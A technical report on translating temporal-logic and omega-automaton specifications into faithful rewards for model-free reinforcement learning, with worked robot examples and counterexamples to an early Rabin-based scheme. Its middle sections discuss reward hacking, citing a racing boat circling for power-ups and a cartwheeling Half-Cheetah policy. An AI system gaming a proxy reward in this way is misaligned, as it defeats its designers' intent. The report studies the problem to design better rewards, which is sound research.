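# Faithful and effective rewards: turning a formal specification into a reward a learner can use

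## Background: how a formal specification becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. An engineer usually writes the reward function, which determines these numbers, by hand. In *Mungojerrie*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2021) compare this to programming in assembly language and propose writing the objective in a formal language and letting a compiler produce the reward.

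A formal specification can be written in a temporal logic or as a type of automaton, and it defines which infinite behaviours count as success. A reward translation is a rule that turns the specification into rewards without knowing the environment's transition probabilities. This is awkward because a specification classifies a whole infinite behaviour as success or failure, while a learner adds up numbers as they arrive.

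### A robot on four cells

A robot moves among four cells, numbered 0 to 3, starting in cell 0. Cell 1 is labeled b, cells 2 and 3 are labeled g, and cell 0 has no label. The specification is "never enter b, and visit g again and again". The labels and specification come from *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018), and the moves are a simplified version of those in the paper. The action *shuttle* takes the robot from cell 0 to cell 3, and from cell 1 or 3 to cell 0. In cell 0 the robot can instead *gamble*, which takes it to cell 2 with probability p and to cell 1 with probability 1 − p, where 0 < p < 1. The only action in cell 2 is *stay*, which keeps the robot there.

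A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a starting state, and a function P(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of moving to s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A run is an infinite sequence of states and actions. A policy maps the run so far to a probability distribution over the next action. A policy is stationary if this distribution depends only on the current state, positional if it also picks a single action in each state, and stochastic if it randomises. A policy with memory may give actions different probabilities on two visits to the same state.

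A policy and an MDP together determine the probability of every finite beginning of a run, which is the product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021, *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*). If the robot tosses a fair coin in cell 0, the beginning "shuttle to 3, shuttle to 0, gamble, arrive in 2" has probability ½ · 1 · ½ · p = p/4. These probabilities determine the probability of any set of runs that a specification can describe. A policy's satisfaction probability is the probability of the set of successful runs.

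Always shuttling gives satisfaction probability 1, and always gambling gives p. The coin-tossing robot also gets p, because it keeps returning to cell 0 until it eventually gambles. The same is true of a robot that gambles once in a million visits. The satisfaction probability therefore jumps from p to 1 when the chance of gambling reaches zero.

This example doesn't require memory, but other specifications do. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. At its home state, the car can idle or drive to the station, and from the station it returns home. A positional policy fails because it either idles forever or keeps going back to the station, so the car has to remember whether it has already been there.

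### Writing the task in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds formulas out of labels, the connectives "not", "and" and "or", and operators that refer to time. X φ holds if φ holds at the next step. ψ U φ ("until") holds if φ holds now or at some later step, and ψ holds at every step before that. F φ holds if φ holds now or at some later step, and G φ holds if φ holds now and at every later step. F φ is an abbreviation for "true U φ", and G φ for "not F not φ".

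The robot's specification is (G not-b) and (GF g). Read from the outside in, GF g means that at every moment a visit to g is still to come, so the robot visits g infinitely often. FG g instead requires that from some moment on the robot is always in a g cell. Staying in cell 2 achieves this, but shuttling does not. The petrol task is (not petrol) U (petrol and X G not petrol).

The specification is evaluated on infinite runs because a finite record may not show whether the robot satisfies it. If the record of the first thousand steps contains a b, the robot has failed permanently. If it contains no b, one may still occur later, and a robot that has visited g five hundred times may never visit it again. Some specifications, such as F g, are satisfied at a definite step, but no finite number of steps is enough to satisfy GF g. The frequency of progress doesn't matter either. For Hahn and colleagues,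 a policy that is certain to make progress every ten steps is better than one that is equally likely to make progress at every step or never.

### Automata that follow the run

A learner acts one step at a time, so it needs something that processes the labels one step at a time, such as an omega-automaton. This automaton has finitely many states and updates its state according to the label of each cell the robot enters. An acceptance condition classifies each infinite run of the automaton as a success or a failure. The properties that such automata can recognise are called omega-regular, and they include every property expressible in LTL.

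The robot's automaton needs only two states, *safe* and *trap*. In *safe*, reading b moves the automaton to *trap*, which has no way out, and reading g or no label keeps it in *safe*. The only accepting transition is the one that reads g in *safe*. The automaton uses Büchi acceptance, the simplest of the common acceptance conditions, which accepts a run if it takes some accepting transition infinitely often.

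This automaton is deterministic, meaning that each label leaves it exactly one move. Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express every specification, and FG g is the standard counterexample. If one recognised FG g, then reading only g's would eventually make it take an accepting transition, because an endless run of g's satisfies FG g. After that transition, it could read one non-g and then more g's until it took another accepting transition. Repeating this forever produces a sequence that the automaton accepts, even though it contains infinitely many non-g's and so violates FG g.

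Richer acceptance conditions fix this. A Rabin condition is a list of pairs of transition sets (B₁, G₁), …, (Bₖ, Gₖ), and the automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair (Bᵢ, Gᵢ), the run takes transitions in Bᵢ only finitely often and some transition in Gᵢ infinitely often. One state and one pair are then enough for FG g, with the transition that reads a non-g in B₁ and the one that reads g in G₁. A parity condition gives every transition a whole number, its colour, and accepts a run based on the colours that recur forever. *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (Esparza, Křetínský and colleagues, 2017) requires the smallest recurring colour to be even, so for FG g we can give non-g colour 1 and g colour 2. The Mungojerrie software instead requires the largest recurring colour, or priority, to be odd. Deterministic Rabin and parity automata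 both cover all omega-regular properties.

### Choices that do not need the future

The other repair keeps Büchi acceptance and gives up determinism. A nondeterministic automaton may have several moves for the same label, and it accepts a sequence if some way of choosing among them yields an accepting run. Nondeterministic Büchi automata also cover every omega-regular property. But the choices that yield an accepting run may depend on labels that have not arrived yet, and a policy in a random environment can use only the past.

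*Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of an automaton that accepts every sequence of a's and b's, but whose choice of move at each step amounts to a prediction of the next letter. The run continues only if the prediction is correct. In an environment that emits a or b by a fair coin toss, every sequence is in the language, so the true satisfaction probability is 1. But the probability that the first n predictions are all correct is 2⁻ⁿ, so the run continues forever with probability 0. A one-state deterministic automaton that accepts everything would have given the right answer, so the error comes from the choice of automaton and not from the property.

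Hahn and colleagues distinguish two probabilities. The semantic probability is the best probability of producing a sequence in the language. The syntactic probability is the best probability of steering the environment and automaton together, without foresight, into an accepting run. It is never larger than the semantic probability. An automaton is *good for MDPs* if the two are equal in every finite MDP. All deterministic automata have this property.

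Limit-deterministic Büchi automata are a useful middle case between deterministic and nondeterministic automata. Such an automaton has two parts. The first contains no accepting transitions, and the second is deterministic, contains all the accepting transitions, and has no way back to the first. In the usual constructions, the only nondeterministic choice is when to jump into the second part and which state to enter. For FG g, the automaton stays in the first part until it jumps, and the run fails if g is false at any later step.

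A policy can make this choice without knowing the future. In a finite MDP, a run settles, with probability 1, into a region where it revisits the same states forever, and the policy can wait until then to jump without any penalty for the delay. *Alternating Good-for-MDPs Automata* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2022) shows that the same idea converts a deterministic Rabin automaton with k pairs. The construction makes k + 1 copies of the automaton. A run stays in copy 0 for as long as needed, then jumps to copy i to commit to pair i. In copy i, visiting the pair's forbidden set ends the run in failure.

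A limit-deterministic automaton is good for MDPs if it meets some mild side conditions, and the standard constructions satisfy them. The 2019 paper by Hahn and colleagues also constructs "slim" automata, which are good for MDPs without being limit-deterministic and never offer more than two moves. According to Esparza and colleagues, an LTL formula may need a limit-deterministic automaton doubly exponential in its length.

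### The product and its end components

The policy needs both the cell and the automaton state to choose an action. Cell 0, for example, looks the same whether or not the robot has been through b. The states of the product are therefore pairs (cell, automaton state). Each action changes the cell according to the environment's probabilities and the automaton state according to the new cell's label. If the automaton is nondeterministic, the policy also chooses among its possible transitions. For limit-deterministic automata, *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) treats a jump as an extra action that changes the automaton state but not the environment state.

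Here is the product for the robot, with all pairs that contain *trap* merged into one state because a run cannot satisfy the specification once b occurs.

| Product state | Action | Next state | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, safe) | shuttle | (3, safe) | yes |
| (0, safe) | gamble | (2, safe) with probability p | yes |
| (0, safe) | gamble | trap with probability 1 − p | no |
| (3, safe) | shuttle | (0, safe) | no |
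| (2, safe) | stay | (2, safe) | yes |
| trap | any | trap | no |

With a good-for-MDPs automaton, maximising the satisfaction probability means maximising the probability of taking accepting transitions infinitely often in the product. When the condition is Büchi, a positional policy on the product is enough. In the original environment, that policy may need memory, which the automaton state provides. For example, when the car is at home, its action depends on whether its automaton state is "been" or "not been".

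Where a run ends up depends on the end components of the product. An end component is a set of states together with some of the actions available in them. These actions never lead outside the set and can lead from any state in it to any other. The robot's product has three end components: (0, safe) and (3, safe), joined by *shuttle*; (2, safe) with *stay*; and *trap*. *Gamble* belongs to none of them because it may lead somewhere the robot cannot return from.

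Under any policy, a run eventually settles in an end component with probability 1. Once a run is inside an end component, some policy can keep it there and take every action in the component infinitely often. If the component contains an accepting transition, the specification can therefore be satisfied from there with probability 1, and the maximum probability of satisfying the specification equals the maximum probability of reaching such a component. The shuttling robot starts in an end component with an accepting transition, and the gambling robot reaches one with probability p.

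A policy can stay inside an accepting end component without satisfying the specification. If the robot could also wait in cell 0, for example, it could stay there forever and never see g. Le and colleagues point out that rewarding a run merely for being in the right component would give such a policy the maximum reward. Conversely, a robot that makes ten round trips to cell 3 and then gambles takes ten accepting transitions, but these do not make the run accepting if it lands in b. Accepting transitions that a policy takes only finitely often are transient, and any reward attached to them is a possible source of error.

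Someone who knows all the transition probabilities can find the accepting end components with graph algorithms and compute the best policy directly, but a reinforcement learner does not know those probabilities.

### Adding up rewards

A learner maximises the expected return, where the return is a summary of the reward sequence r₀, r₁, r₂, …. The discounted return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The total return is the undiscounted sum (γ = 1), which makes sense if it stays finite, for instance because each episode ends with probability 1 and all later rewards are zero. The average return is the long-run limit of the expected reward per step, or the lower limit if the averages do not converge.

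These summaries can rank the same two sequences differently. Suppose one sequence gives a reward of 1 for five steps and then 0 forever, while another gives 0 for twenty steps and then 1 forever. At γ = 0.9, the discounted return is about 4.1 for the first and 1.2 for the second. At γ = 0.99, it is 4.9 for the first and about 82 for the second. The average return is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Büchi acceptance depends only on what recurs forever, so a discount factor that favours early rewards is a constant concern. Alur and colleagues also allow the discount factor to vary from state to state, which is less standard.

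Rewards can also depend on history. A reward machine is a finite-state machine that takes events in the environment as input and sets the reward for the next transition according to its current state. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses coffee delivery as an example. In the first machine state the agent receives no reward, and picking up coffee moves the machine to the second state. There, reaching the office gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, while stepping on a decoration ends it with no reward. The reward depends on history if only the environment state is considered, but it is an ordinary reward function of the environment state and machine state together, as in the product construction.

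Sources differ on what reward machines can express. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) ranks them below omega-automata because, it says, they cannot express properties of infinite sequences. That seems hasty, since Toro Icarte and colleagues explicitly allow machines that never terminate, and Le and colleagues run them forever under the average return. A reward machine does lack an acceptance condition. It outputs numbers, and whether those numbers capture "infinitely often" depends on how the learner combines them.

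### The learner, and the three steps

A model-based learner estimates the transition probabilities and then plans with them. A model-free learner learns the value of actions directly, without estimating those probabilities. In the usual setting, the model-free learner can either reset the environment to its starting state or take an action and observe the resulting state.

Q-learning is the standard model-free algorithm. It keeps a table with one number Q(s, a) for each state and action, an estimate of the discounted return from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step from s to s′ with reward r, it updates one entry:

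Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′ and α is the learning rate. Take α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and an entry that stands at 0. If the step pays 1 and the best entry at s′ is 2, the new value is 0.5 · (1 + 1.8) = 1.4. The learner mostly takes the action with the highest entry and now and then, with probability ε, a random one. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, the table converges to the true values with probability 1, provided the learner keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace (their sum must be infinite and the sum of their squares finite).

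For a specification, s is a product state. The software does not need to build the product in advance. It runs the automaton alongside the environment, gives the learner the pair of current states, and adds any jump actions to the actions the learner can choose.

*Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) divides the job into three steps: choosing the automaton, turning its acceptance condition into rewards, and running the learner.

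The choice of automaton in the first step matters because equivalent automata can differ in how well a learner does with them. In *Mungojerrie*, Hahn and colleagues compared two automata for (FG x) or (GF y) on an environment with 108 decision points arranged in two long chains. In one chain the agent sees many x's at first and then only y's, and in the other the reverse; chance decides which chain it enters. After 2,000 episodes with one automaton, Q-learning reliably found a policy that succeeds with probability 1. With the other, which makes it easy to commit too early to "x forever", it mostly ended with a success probability of 0.5.

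Most of the difficulty is in the second step. The rewards chosen there determine which policies are optimal for the learner in the third step and affect how long it takes to find one. The first attempts took the rewards directly from a Rabin condition, as if this step were routine, but that approach can fail.

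## What it means for a reward to be faithful

The usual standard for judging a translation has two parts, which Hahn, Perez and colleagues named in a 2020 paper on reward schemes. They call a translation faithful if "maximizing reward means maximizing probability of achieving the objective", and effective if learners quickly converge to optimal policies. Earlier that year, *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) had presented much the same schemes and theorems without using either word.

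The 2020 paper acknowledges award 2009022 from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). The award's abstract describes a faithful translation as one where "greater reward means higher probability of satisfying the objective". This is a different requirement from the paper's because it compares any two policies. The paper's wording concerns only the policies with the most reward, so a reward can meet it while putting all the other policies in an absurd order.

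The group's later work still defines "faithful" by what happens when the learner maximises reward, as in the abstract of a paper on combining several objectives that NSF lists under the award. Hahn and colleagues prove that policies with the highest reward have the highest satisfaction probability, and that a positional policy earns the largest conceivable reward exactly when it satisfies the specification with probability 1. They prove nothing about whether reward ranks the remaining policies by satisfaction probability.

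### Three grades

Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π and Sat(π) for its satisfaction probability.

A translation is *optimality-preserving* if every policy that maximises J also maximises Sat. Alur and colleagues define the translation as a computable function of the states, actions, starting state, labels and specification, but not of the transition probabilities P, so the condition must hold for every P. This definition matches the 2020 wording of Hahn and colleagues. In this report, "faithful" without qualification means optimality-preserving.

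A reward can be faithful even if it favours some of the best policies over others, such as those that reach g sooner, as long as no worse policy also earns the highest return. The condition holds trivially if no policy attains the highest return because a slightly better one always exists. Alur and colleagues rule out this case in one of their impossibility theorems by requiring that a reward-maximising policy exists.

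Many translations also change the environment, for instance by adding the automaton's state. For these translations, Alur and colleagues require a map from policies in the new environment to policies in the old one, and the map must turn every reward-maximising policy into one with the highest satisfaction probability. A program must also be able to simulate the new environment using the old one as a black box, because P is unknown.

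A translation is *order-preserving* if J(π) ≥ J(π′) implies Sat(π) ≥ Sat(π′) for any two policies π and π′. A policy with a higher return then never has a lower satisfaction probability, and two policies with equal returns have equal satisfaction probabilities. Without the second condition, a reward that is always 0 would qualify, even though it gives the learner no information. The second condition excludes this reward whenever two policies differ in satisfaction probability. Every order-preserving translation is also optimality-preserving, because a policy with the highest return must also have the highest satisfaction probability.

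A translation is *robust* if being close to the best reward guarantees being close to the best satisfaction probability. In the definition by Alur and colleagues, for every ε > 0 there must be an ε′ > 0 such that every policy within ε′ of the highest return is within ε of the highest satisfaction probability. A policy that attains the highest return is within every ε′ of it, so it must also attain the highest satisfaction probability. Robust translations are therefore optimality-preserving. The value of ε′ may depend on P, however, so an engineer who knows that a translation is robust still doesn't know how close is close enough. (Alur and colleagues also call a specification robust if its best policies remain nearly best after small errors in P, which is a separate property.)

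A reward achieves all three grades at once if J(π) equals Sat(π) for every policy. Alur and colleagues construct such an average reward for "eventually g" and "never b".

### Right at the top, wrong below

Suppose an environment has three possible policies. Policy A always satisfies the specification. Policy B satisfies it with probability 0.3 and otherwise fails before taking any accepting transition. Policy C takes a hundred transient accepting transitions and then always fails. The rewards in the table come from a scheme that ends the run with probability 1 − ζ at each accepting transition and gives a reward of 1 when it does so. With ζ = 0.99, policy C's expected reward is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 0.63.

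| Policy | Satisfaction probability | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0 | 0.63 |

A is the best policy by either measure, so the reward is faithful here. It is also robust among these three policies, because only A comes within 0.3 of the highest reward. But it isn't order-preserving, since C gets twice as much reward as B but never succeeds.

This error would be harmless if the learner always found A. Suppose instead that it has learned B and then discovers C. Its reward doubles, but its satisfaction probability drops from 0.3 to 0. If training stops there, the engineer gets the worst of the three policies, even though the reward never fell during training. The same problem arises when an engineer uses reward to choose between two saved policies, or when the learner's neural network is too small to represent A.

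In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) care about the whole ordering of policies because reinforcement learning often settles on suboptimal ones, and better optimisation can then change behaviour abruptly. One of their examples is Half-Cheetah, a widely studied simulated running task, where researchers found a cartwheeling policy that exceeded earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator.

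Failing to maximise the reward can also help if the reward is unfaithful. Hahn and colleagues tested a simple reward of 1 per accepting transition in an environment where they knew that maximising it gives the wrong policy. They reported that Q-learning nevertheless found the best policy for the specification, and concluded that the learner hadn't maximised the reward. A good experimental result is therefore weak evidence that the reward is faithful.

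### Almost the best reward, half the probability

The four-cell robot shows that a reward scheme can be faithful without being robust. Suppose the robot's gamble succeeds with probability ½ and we use the scheme from the table with ζ = 0.99. Always shuttling earns 1 and satisfies the specification with probability 1. Only policies that satisfy the specification with probability 1 can earn that much, so the scheme is faithful for this robot.

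The robot that gambles once in a million visits to cell 0 has an expected reward of 0.99995. The scheme ends the run with probability about 1/100 on each visit, almost always before the robot gambles. In the real environment nothing ends the run early, so the robot's satisfaction probability is only ½. If it gambles even less often, the expected reward gets closer to 1 but the satisfaction probability stays at ½, so no ε′ is small enough.

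The reward also ranks policies in the wrong order. Suppose another robot tosses a fair coin once, at the start, and then either shuttles forever or gambles immediately. Its reward and its satisfaction probability are both ¾, so it earns less reward than the one-in-a-million gambler but is more likely to succeed. Raising ζ doesn't solve this, because for any ζ below 1 the robot can gamble rarely enough to earn nearly the full reward.

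### One reward for all environments, or one parameter for each

The definition of optimality-preserving by Alur and colleagues requires a single reward that works for all transition probabilities P, so that maximising the reward maximises the satisfaction probability whatever P is. The theorem of Hahn and colleagues instead gives a threshold ζ₀ < 1 that can depend on the environment, and the scheme is faithful in that environment for every ζ with ζ₀ ≤ ζ < 1.

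To see why this matters, remove policies A and C and give the learner a choice between B and a new policy D, which enters a loop. At each step the loop breaks with probability δ, and the run then fails for good. Otherwise D takes an accepting transition. For any δ above 0 the loop eventually breaks, so D has satisfaction probability 0 and B is the better policy. D's expected reward is

(1 − δ)(1 − ζ) / ((1 − δ)(1 − ζ) + δ),

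which is the probability that the scheme ends the run before the loop breaks.

| ζ | δ | Reward of D | Reward of B | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.3 | yes |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.3 | no |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.3 | yes |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.3 | no |

An adequate ζ exists for every δ, but any fixed ζ fails for some smaller δ. All four rows have the same states, actions, labels and specification, so the translation receives the same input for each. Experience may not distinguish them either. A loop with δ = 0.0001 survives a thousand steps about 90% of the time, so it can look the same as a loop with δ = 0, which always survives and would make D the best policy.

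An engineer with partial knowledge of P can do better. If she knows that δ is at least 0.01, ζ = 0.996 is enough for this environment. Alur and colleagues say that without such a bound, practitioners choose a large default value and hope it is large enough. They note the same dependence on P in a scheme with two discount factors. In 2021 they left open whether any optimality-preserving translation from LTL to rewards could avoid this dependence. Le and colleagues have since given one that does, for average reward, using a reward machine. Calling a reward "faithful" can therefore mean either that the same reward works in every environment or that each environment has some setting of the reward that works. Under the second meaning, the engineer still doesn't know which setting to use.

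### A faithful reward for the wrong specification

Hahn and colleagues open their 2020 paper by using "faithful" in a broader sense, for the "faithful translation of designer's intent" into reward. Their definition covers only part of that, because it starts from an existing specification. Under that definition, a faithful reward reproduces any mistake in the specification.

Suppose the robot's g cells are delivery points and the engineer wanted a delivery every few minutes. A robot that waits longer and longer between deliveries still satisfies the specification. Skalse and colleagues cite a well-known example in which a racing boat went in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. Its designers had used an ordinary game score as the reward. If they had instead written "collect power-ups infinitely often" as a formal specification, circling would have satisfied it, and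 a faithful reward would have taught the boat to circle.

A formal specification lets one test a policy without using the reward. After training, Hahn and colleagues used a model checker, a program that analyses the known environment exactly, to compute the probability that each learned policy satisfied its specification. Such a check can reveal an unfaithful reward or incomplete learning, but not a specification that permits the wrong behaviour, because the specification is the criterion for the check.

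### Unhackability

Skalse and colleagues study a related question about a true reward and a proxy that the learner optimises in its place. Let J₁ and J₂ be the expected returns under the two rewards. The pair is *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

and *unhackable* otherwise. The definition is relative to one environment. Ties don't count as disagreement, so a constant reward is unhackable with respect to any other reward.

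If we treat the satisfaction probability as the true reward, policies B and C make the reward in the first table hackable, even though it is faithful. A proxy can also be unhackable without being faithful. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1, and the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. No choice of rooms scores higher than another on the true reward but lower on the proxy, so the pair is unhackable. But a robot that skips only the kitchen gets the highest possible proxy reward and just 2 of the 3 available points of true reward, so the proxy isn't faithful.

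Another definition of hacking is closer to faithfulness. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) recounts, Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy hackable if it correlates with the true reward under a chosen reference policy, but the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the reference policy. A faithful reward can't be hackable in this sense, because no reference policy has a higher satisfaction probability than the policy that maximises it.

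The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues shows how strong their requirement is. It applies to any set of stationary policies that contains an open set, which means roughly that the set includes some policy along with every slight variation of its action probabilities. If two rewards are unhackable on such a set, either they rank all its policies identically or one of them gives every policy in the set the same return. The theorem covers the set of all stationary policies, the set of policies whose return is within some ε of the best, and the set of nearly deterministic policies, so excluding bad or very random policies does not avoid the result.

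The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current transition. Under these assumptions the return is a linear function,

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a),

where the sum runs over all states and actions, R(s, a) is the expected reward for action a in state s, and F(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that π takes a in s.

Satisfaction probability doesn't meet this assumption, even on the product. As the four-cell robot's chance of gambling shrinks to zero, its discounted visit counts approach those of a robot that never gambles. Any linear function of the counts would also approach its value for that robot, but the satisfaction probability jumps from p to 1 when the chance reaches zero. We therefore can't use the theorem to determine whether a reward and a satisfaction probability are unhackable.

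Skalse and colleagues also give a simpler argument for policies with memory, and it does carry over. Suppose a discounted reward and the satisfaction probability never rank two policies in opposite orders, and neither is the same for all policies. Then some policy is best by both measures and some policy is worst by both. Let π_λ be the policy that randomly picks one of these two at the start, the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise, and follows it from then on. The reward and the satisfaction probability of π_λ both rise linearly as λ goes from 0 to 1.

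Any policy π then has the same reward as π_α for exactly one α, and the same satisfaction probability as π_β for exactly one β. If α and β differed, π_λ with λ halfway between them would have either more reward than π and a lower satisfaction probability, or less reward and a higher one. So α = β for every policy, and the reward is a rescaled satisfaction probability, J(π) = a + b · Sat(π) for some constants a and b > 0.

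No discounted reward on the robot's product can have this form, so none is order-preserving over all policies. As the chance of gambling goes to zero, the discounted return changes continuously, because the first gamble moves so far into the future that it hardly affects the sum, but the satisfaction probability jumps.

It is less clear how much this should worry an engineer. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", since it also counts policies with low proxy reward and high true reward, which a learner is unlikely to come across. They suggest that future work could ignore disagreements when the true values differ only slightly. That change wouldn't help in the robot example, because the one-in-a-million gambler and the coin-tosser differ by ¼ in satisfaction probability.

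Restricting the policies to a finite set helps more. Skalse and colleagues prove that, on any finite set of policies that don't all have the same visit counts, every reward forms an unhackable pair with some non-constant reward that ranks the policies differently. The deterministic positional policies on a product form such a set, and the scheme from the first table preserves their order once ζ is close enough to 1. A run with N accepting transitions earns 1 − ζᴺ on average, which tends to 0 as ζ approaches 1 if N is finite and equals 1 if N is infinite. Each policy's reward therefore tends to its satisfaction probability, and with finitely many policies some ζ puts every pair with different satisfaction probabilities in the right order. In the table, ζ = 0.999 already lowers C's reward to about 0.10, below B's 0.3. But a learner that explores at random follows stochastic policies while it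 trains, and no ζ below 1 preserves the order over all of those.

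## How rewards copied from the acceptance condition go wrong

The scheme that ends runs at accepting transitions ranks weak policies badly, but it still ranks a best policy first when ζ is close enough to 1. The first scheme for omega-regular specifications can fail to do even that. Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014) proposed it in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, and it is probably what most engineers would try first.

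They track the specification with a deterministic Rabin automaton. For each of its pairs (Bᵢ, Gᵢ), they pay the learner for Gᵢ, which should recur forever, and charge it for Bᵢ, which should not:

ρᵢ = R₊ in Gᵢ, −R₋ in Bᵢ, and 0 everywhere else,

where R₊ and R₋ are positive numbers. An automaton with k pairs gives k such rewards. The engineer trains a separate policy on each and then checks whether any of them satisfies the specification with probability 1, by looking at which product states each policy can go on visiting forever. Sadigh and colleagues attach the rewards to product states. Hahn and colleagues restate the scheme with rewards on transitions, which makes no difference to the argument.

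The theorem of Sadigh and colleagues covers specifications that some policy satisfies with probability 1. They claim that, for some pair i, maximising the discounted return under ρᵢ produces such a policy whenever γ and the penalty are both above certain thresholds. Intuitively, a γ close to 1 encourages the learner to keep visiting Gᵢ forever, while a heavy penalty deters it from visiting Bᵢ forever. They conjecture that the method also finds the best policy when no policy reaches probability 1.

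The two thresholds can't be independent. Suppose the only way to succeed is to pass through Bᵢ once and then stay in Gᵢ forever. At γ = 0.98, the later rewards, discounted to the moment of the penalty, total 49R₊. If R₋ is larger than that, the learner does better to stay where it is and receive no reward. This is easy to repair by setting the penalty first and then raising γ.

Hahn and colleagues raise the more serious objections. They use the average reward, which a single penalty doesn't change. In a finite environment, the positional policies that are optimal for all γ close enough to 1 also maximize the average reward. So if every policy that maximizes the average reward fails the specification, raising γ towards 1 can't make the claim true.

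### A gamble that pays better than a safe loop

The first counterexample, which Hahn and colleagues call riskReward, is the four-cell robot. Its specification needs only one Rabin pair, with G₁ containing the accepting transition and B₁ empty. Because B₁ is empty, the scheme has no penalties. It gives a reward of R₊ for each accepting transition and 0 otherwise.

A robot that reaches cell 2 takes an accepting transition at every step from then on, while the shuttling robot takes one every second step. With R₊ = 1 and a probability p = 0.9 that the gamble succeeds, the two policies compare as follows.

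| Policy | Satisfaction probability | Average reward | Discounted return at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shuttle | 1 | 0.5 | 50.3 |
| Gamble at once | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90 |

The learner that maximises reward takes the risk, and one robot in ten ends up in b. This contradicts the theorem, because a policy with satisfaction probability 1 exists.

Changing R₊ doesn't help, because it multiplies both returns by the same factor. Following the theorem by raising γ doesn't help either. Shuttling returns 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²) and gambling returns p/(1 − γ), so gambling has the higher return whenever p(1 + γ) > 1. At p = 0.9, the learner therefore wrongly prefers gambling for any γ above 1/9, and chooses correctly only below that, where it gives little weight to rewards after the first step.

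The learner can prefer a gamble even when it will probably fail. A safe loop that takes an accepting transition every k steps has average reward 1/k, so the learner prefers any one-off gamble with a probability of success p > 1/k, provided that success then lets it take accepting transitions at every step. If a full round of deliveries takes 100 steps, a 2% chance of success is enough.

One fix is to penalize the robot for entering the trap, using an equivalent automaton with every transition inside *trap* in B₁. The gambler's average reward is then 0.9R₊ − 0.1R₋, so shuttling earns more once R₋ exceeds 4R₊ (or 49R₊ at p = 0.99). The claim allows an arbitrarily large penalty, so it would hold for this robot with the new automaton.

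But some failures involve no transition that can be penalised. If cell 1 loses its label b and becomes a dead end, and the specification is shortened to GF g, a gambler that lands in cell 1 fails because it never sees g again. From then on it reads only "no label". The shuttling robot also reads "no label" at every second step, in cell 0, so those transitions can't belong to B₁. Even if they did, the shuttling robot would be penalised on half of its steps and the gambler on a tenth of its steps, on average.

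The robot example shows where the proof by Sadigh and colleagues goes wrong. They suppose that some reward-maximising policy fails the specification, pick a state from which it never visits G₁, and observe that its return from that state is at most 0. They then argue that a satisfying policy earns a positive return from the same state, which would contradict optimality. For the gambler, that state is *trap*. The shuttling robot would also earn 0 from *trap*, and it satisfies the specification only because it never goes there, so there is no contradiction.

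### Two ways to succeed and a reward for only one

The second counterexample of Hahn and colleagues, twoPairs, doesn't involve frequency at all. A robot moves on a grid of four cells:

| | Left column | Right column |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | start, no label | g₁ |
| Bottom row | g₂ | b |

In every cell, the robot can *rest*, which keeps it there, or *go*. Going takes it to the other cell in the same row with probability p and to the other cell in the same column with probability 1 − p, where 0 < p < 1. The specification is (FG g₁ or FG g₂) and G not-b, so the robot must eventually settle on one of the two good labels and never enter b.

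The best policy is to go once from the start, which takes the robot to the g₁ cell or the g₂ cell, and then rest there. This policy satisfies the specification with probability 1.

A Rabin automaton for this specification needs two pairs. In the simplest version, which again has the states *safe* and *trap*, G₁ contains the transition that reads g₁ in *safe*, and B₁ contains every other transition. The second pair is defined the same way for g₂. Under ρ₁, the robot receives R₊ for each step it stays in the g₁ cell and is penalized R₋ for each step it stays anywhere else, including the g₂ cell, even though staying there satisfies the specification.

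So under ρ₁ the robot tries to end up in the g₁ cell. Let x be its best probability of doing so. From the start, going takes it there with probability p. With probability 1 − p it arrives in the g₂ cell instead and has to go again, which returns it to the start with probability 1 − p and drops it into b with probability p. This gives

x = p + (1 − p)²x.

Since 1 − (1 − p)² = p(2 − p), the solution is x = 1/(2 − p).

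Under ρ₂ the robot aims for the g₂ cell. It gets there directly with probability 1 − p. Otherwise it lands in the g₁ cell, from which it returns to the start with probability p and falls into b with probability 1 − p. Its best probability y satisfies

y = (1 − p) + p²y,

so y = 1/(1 + p).

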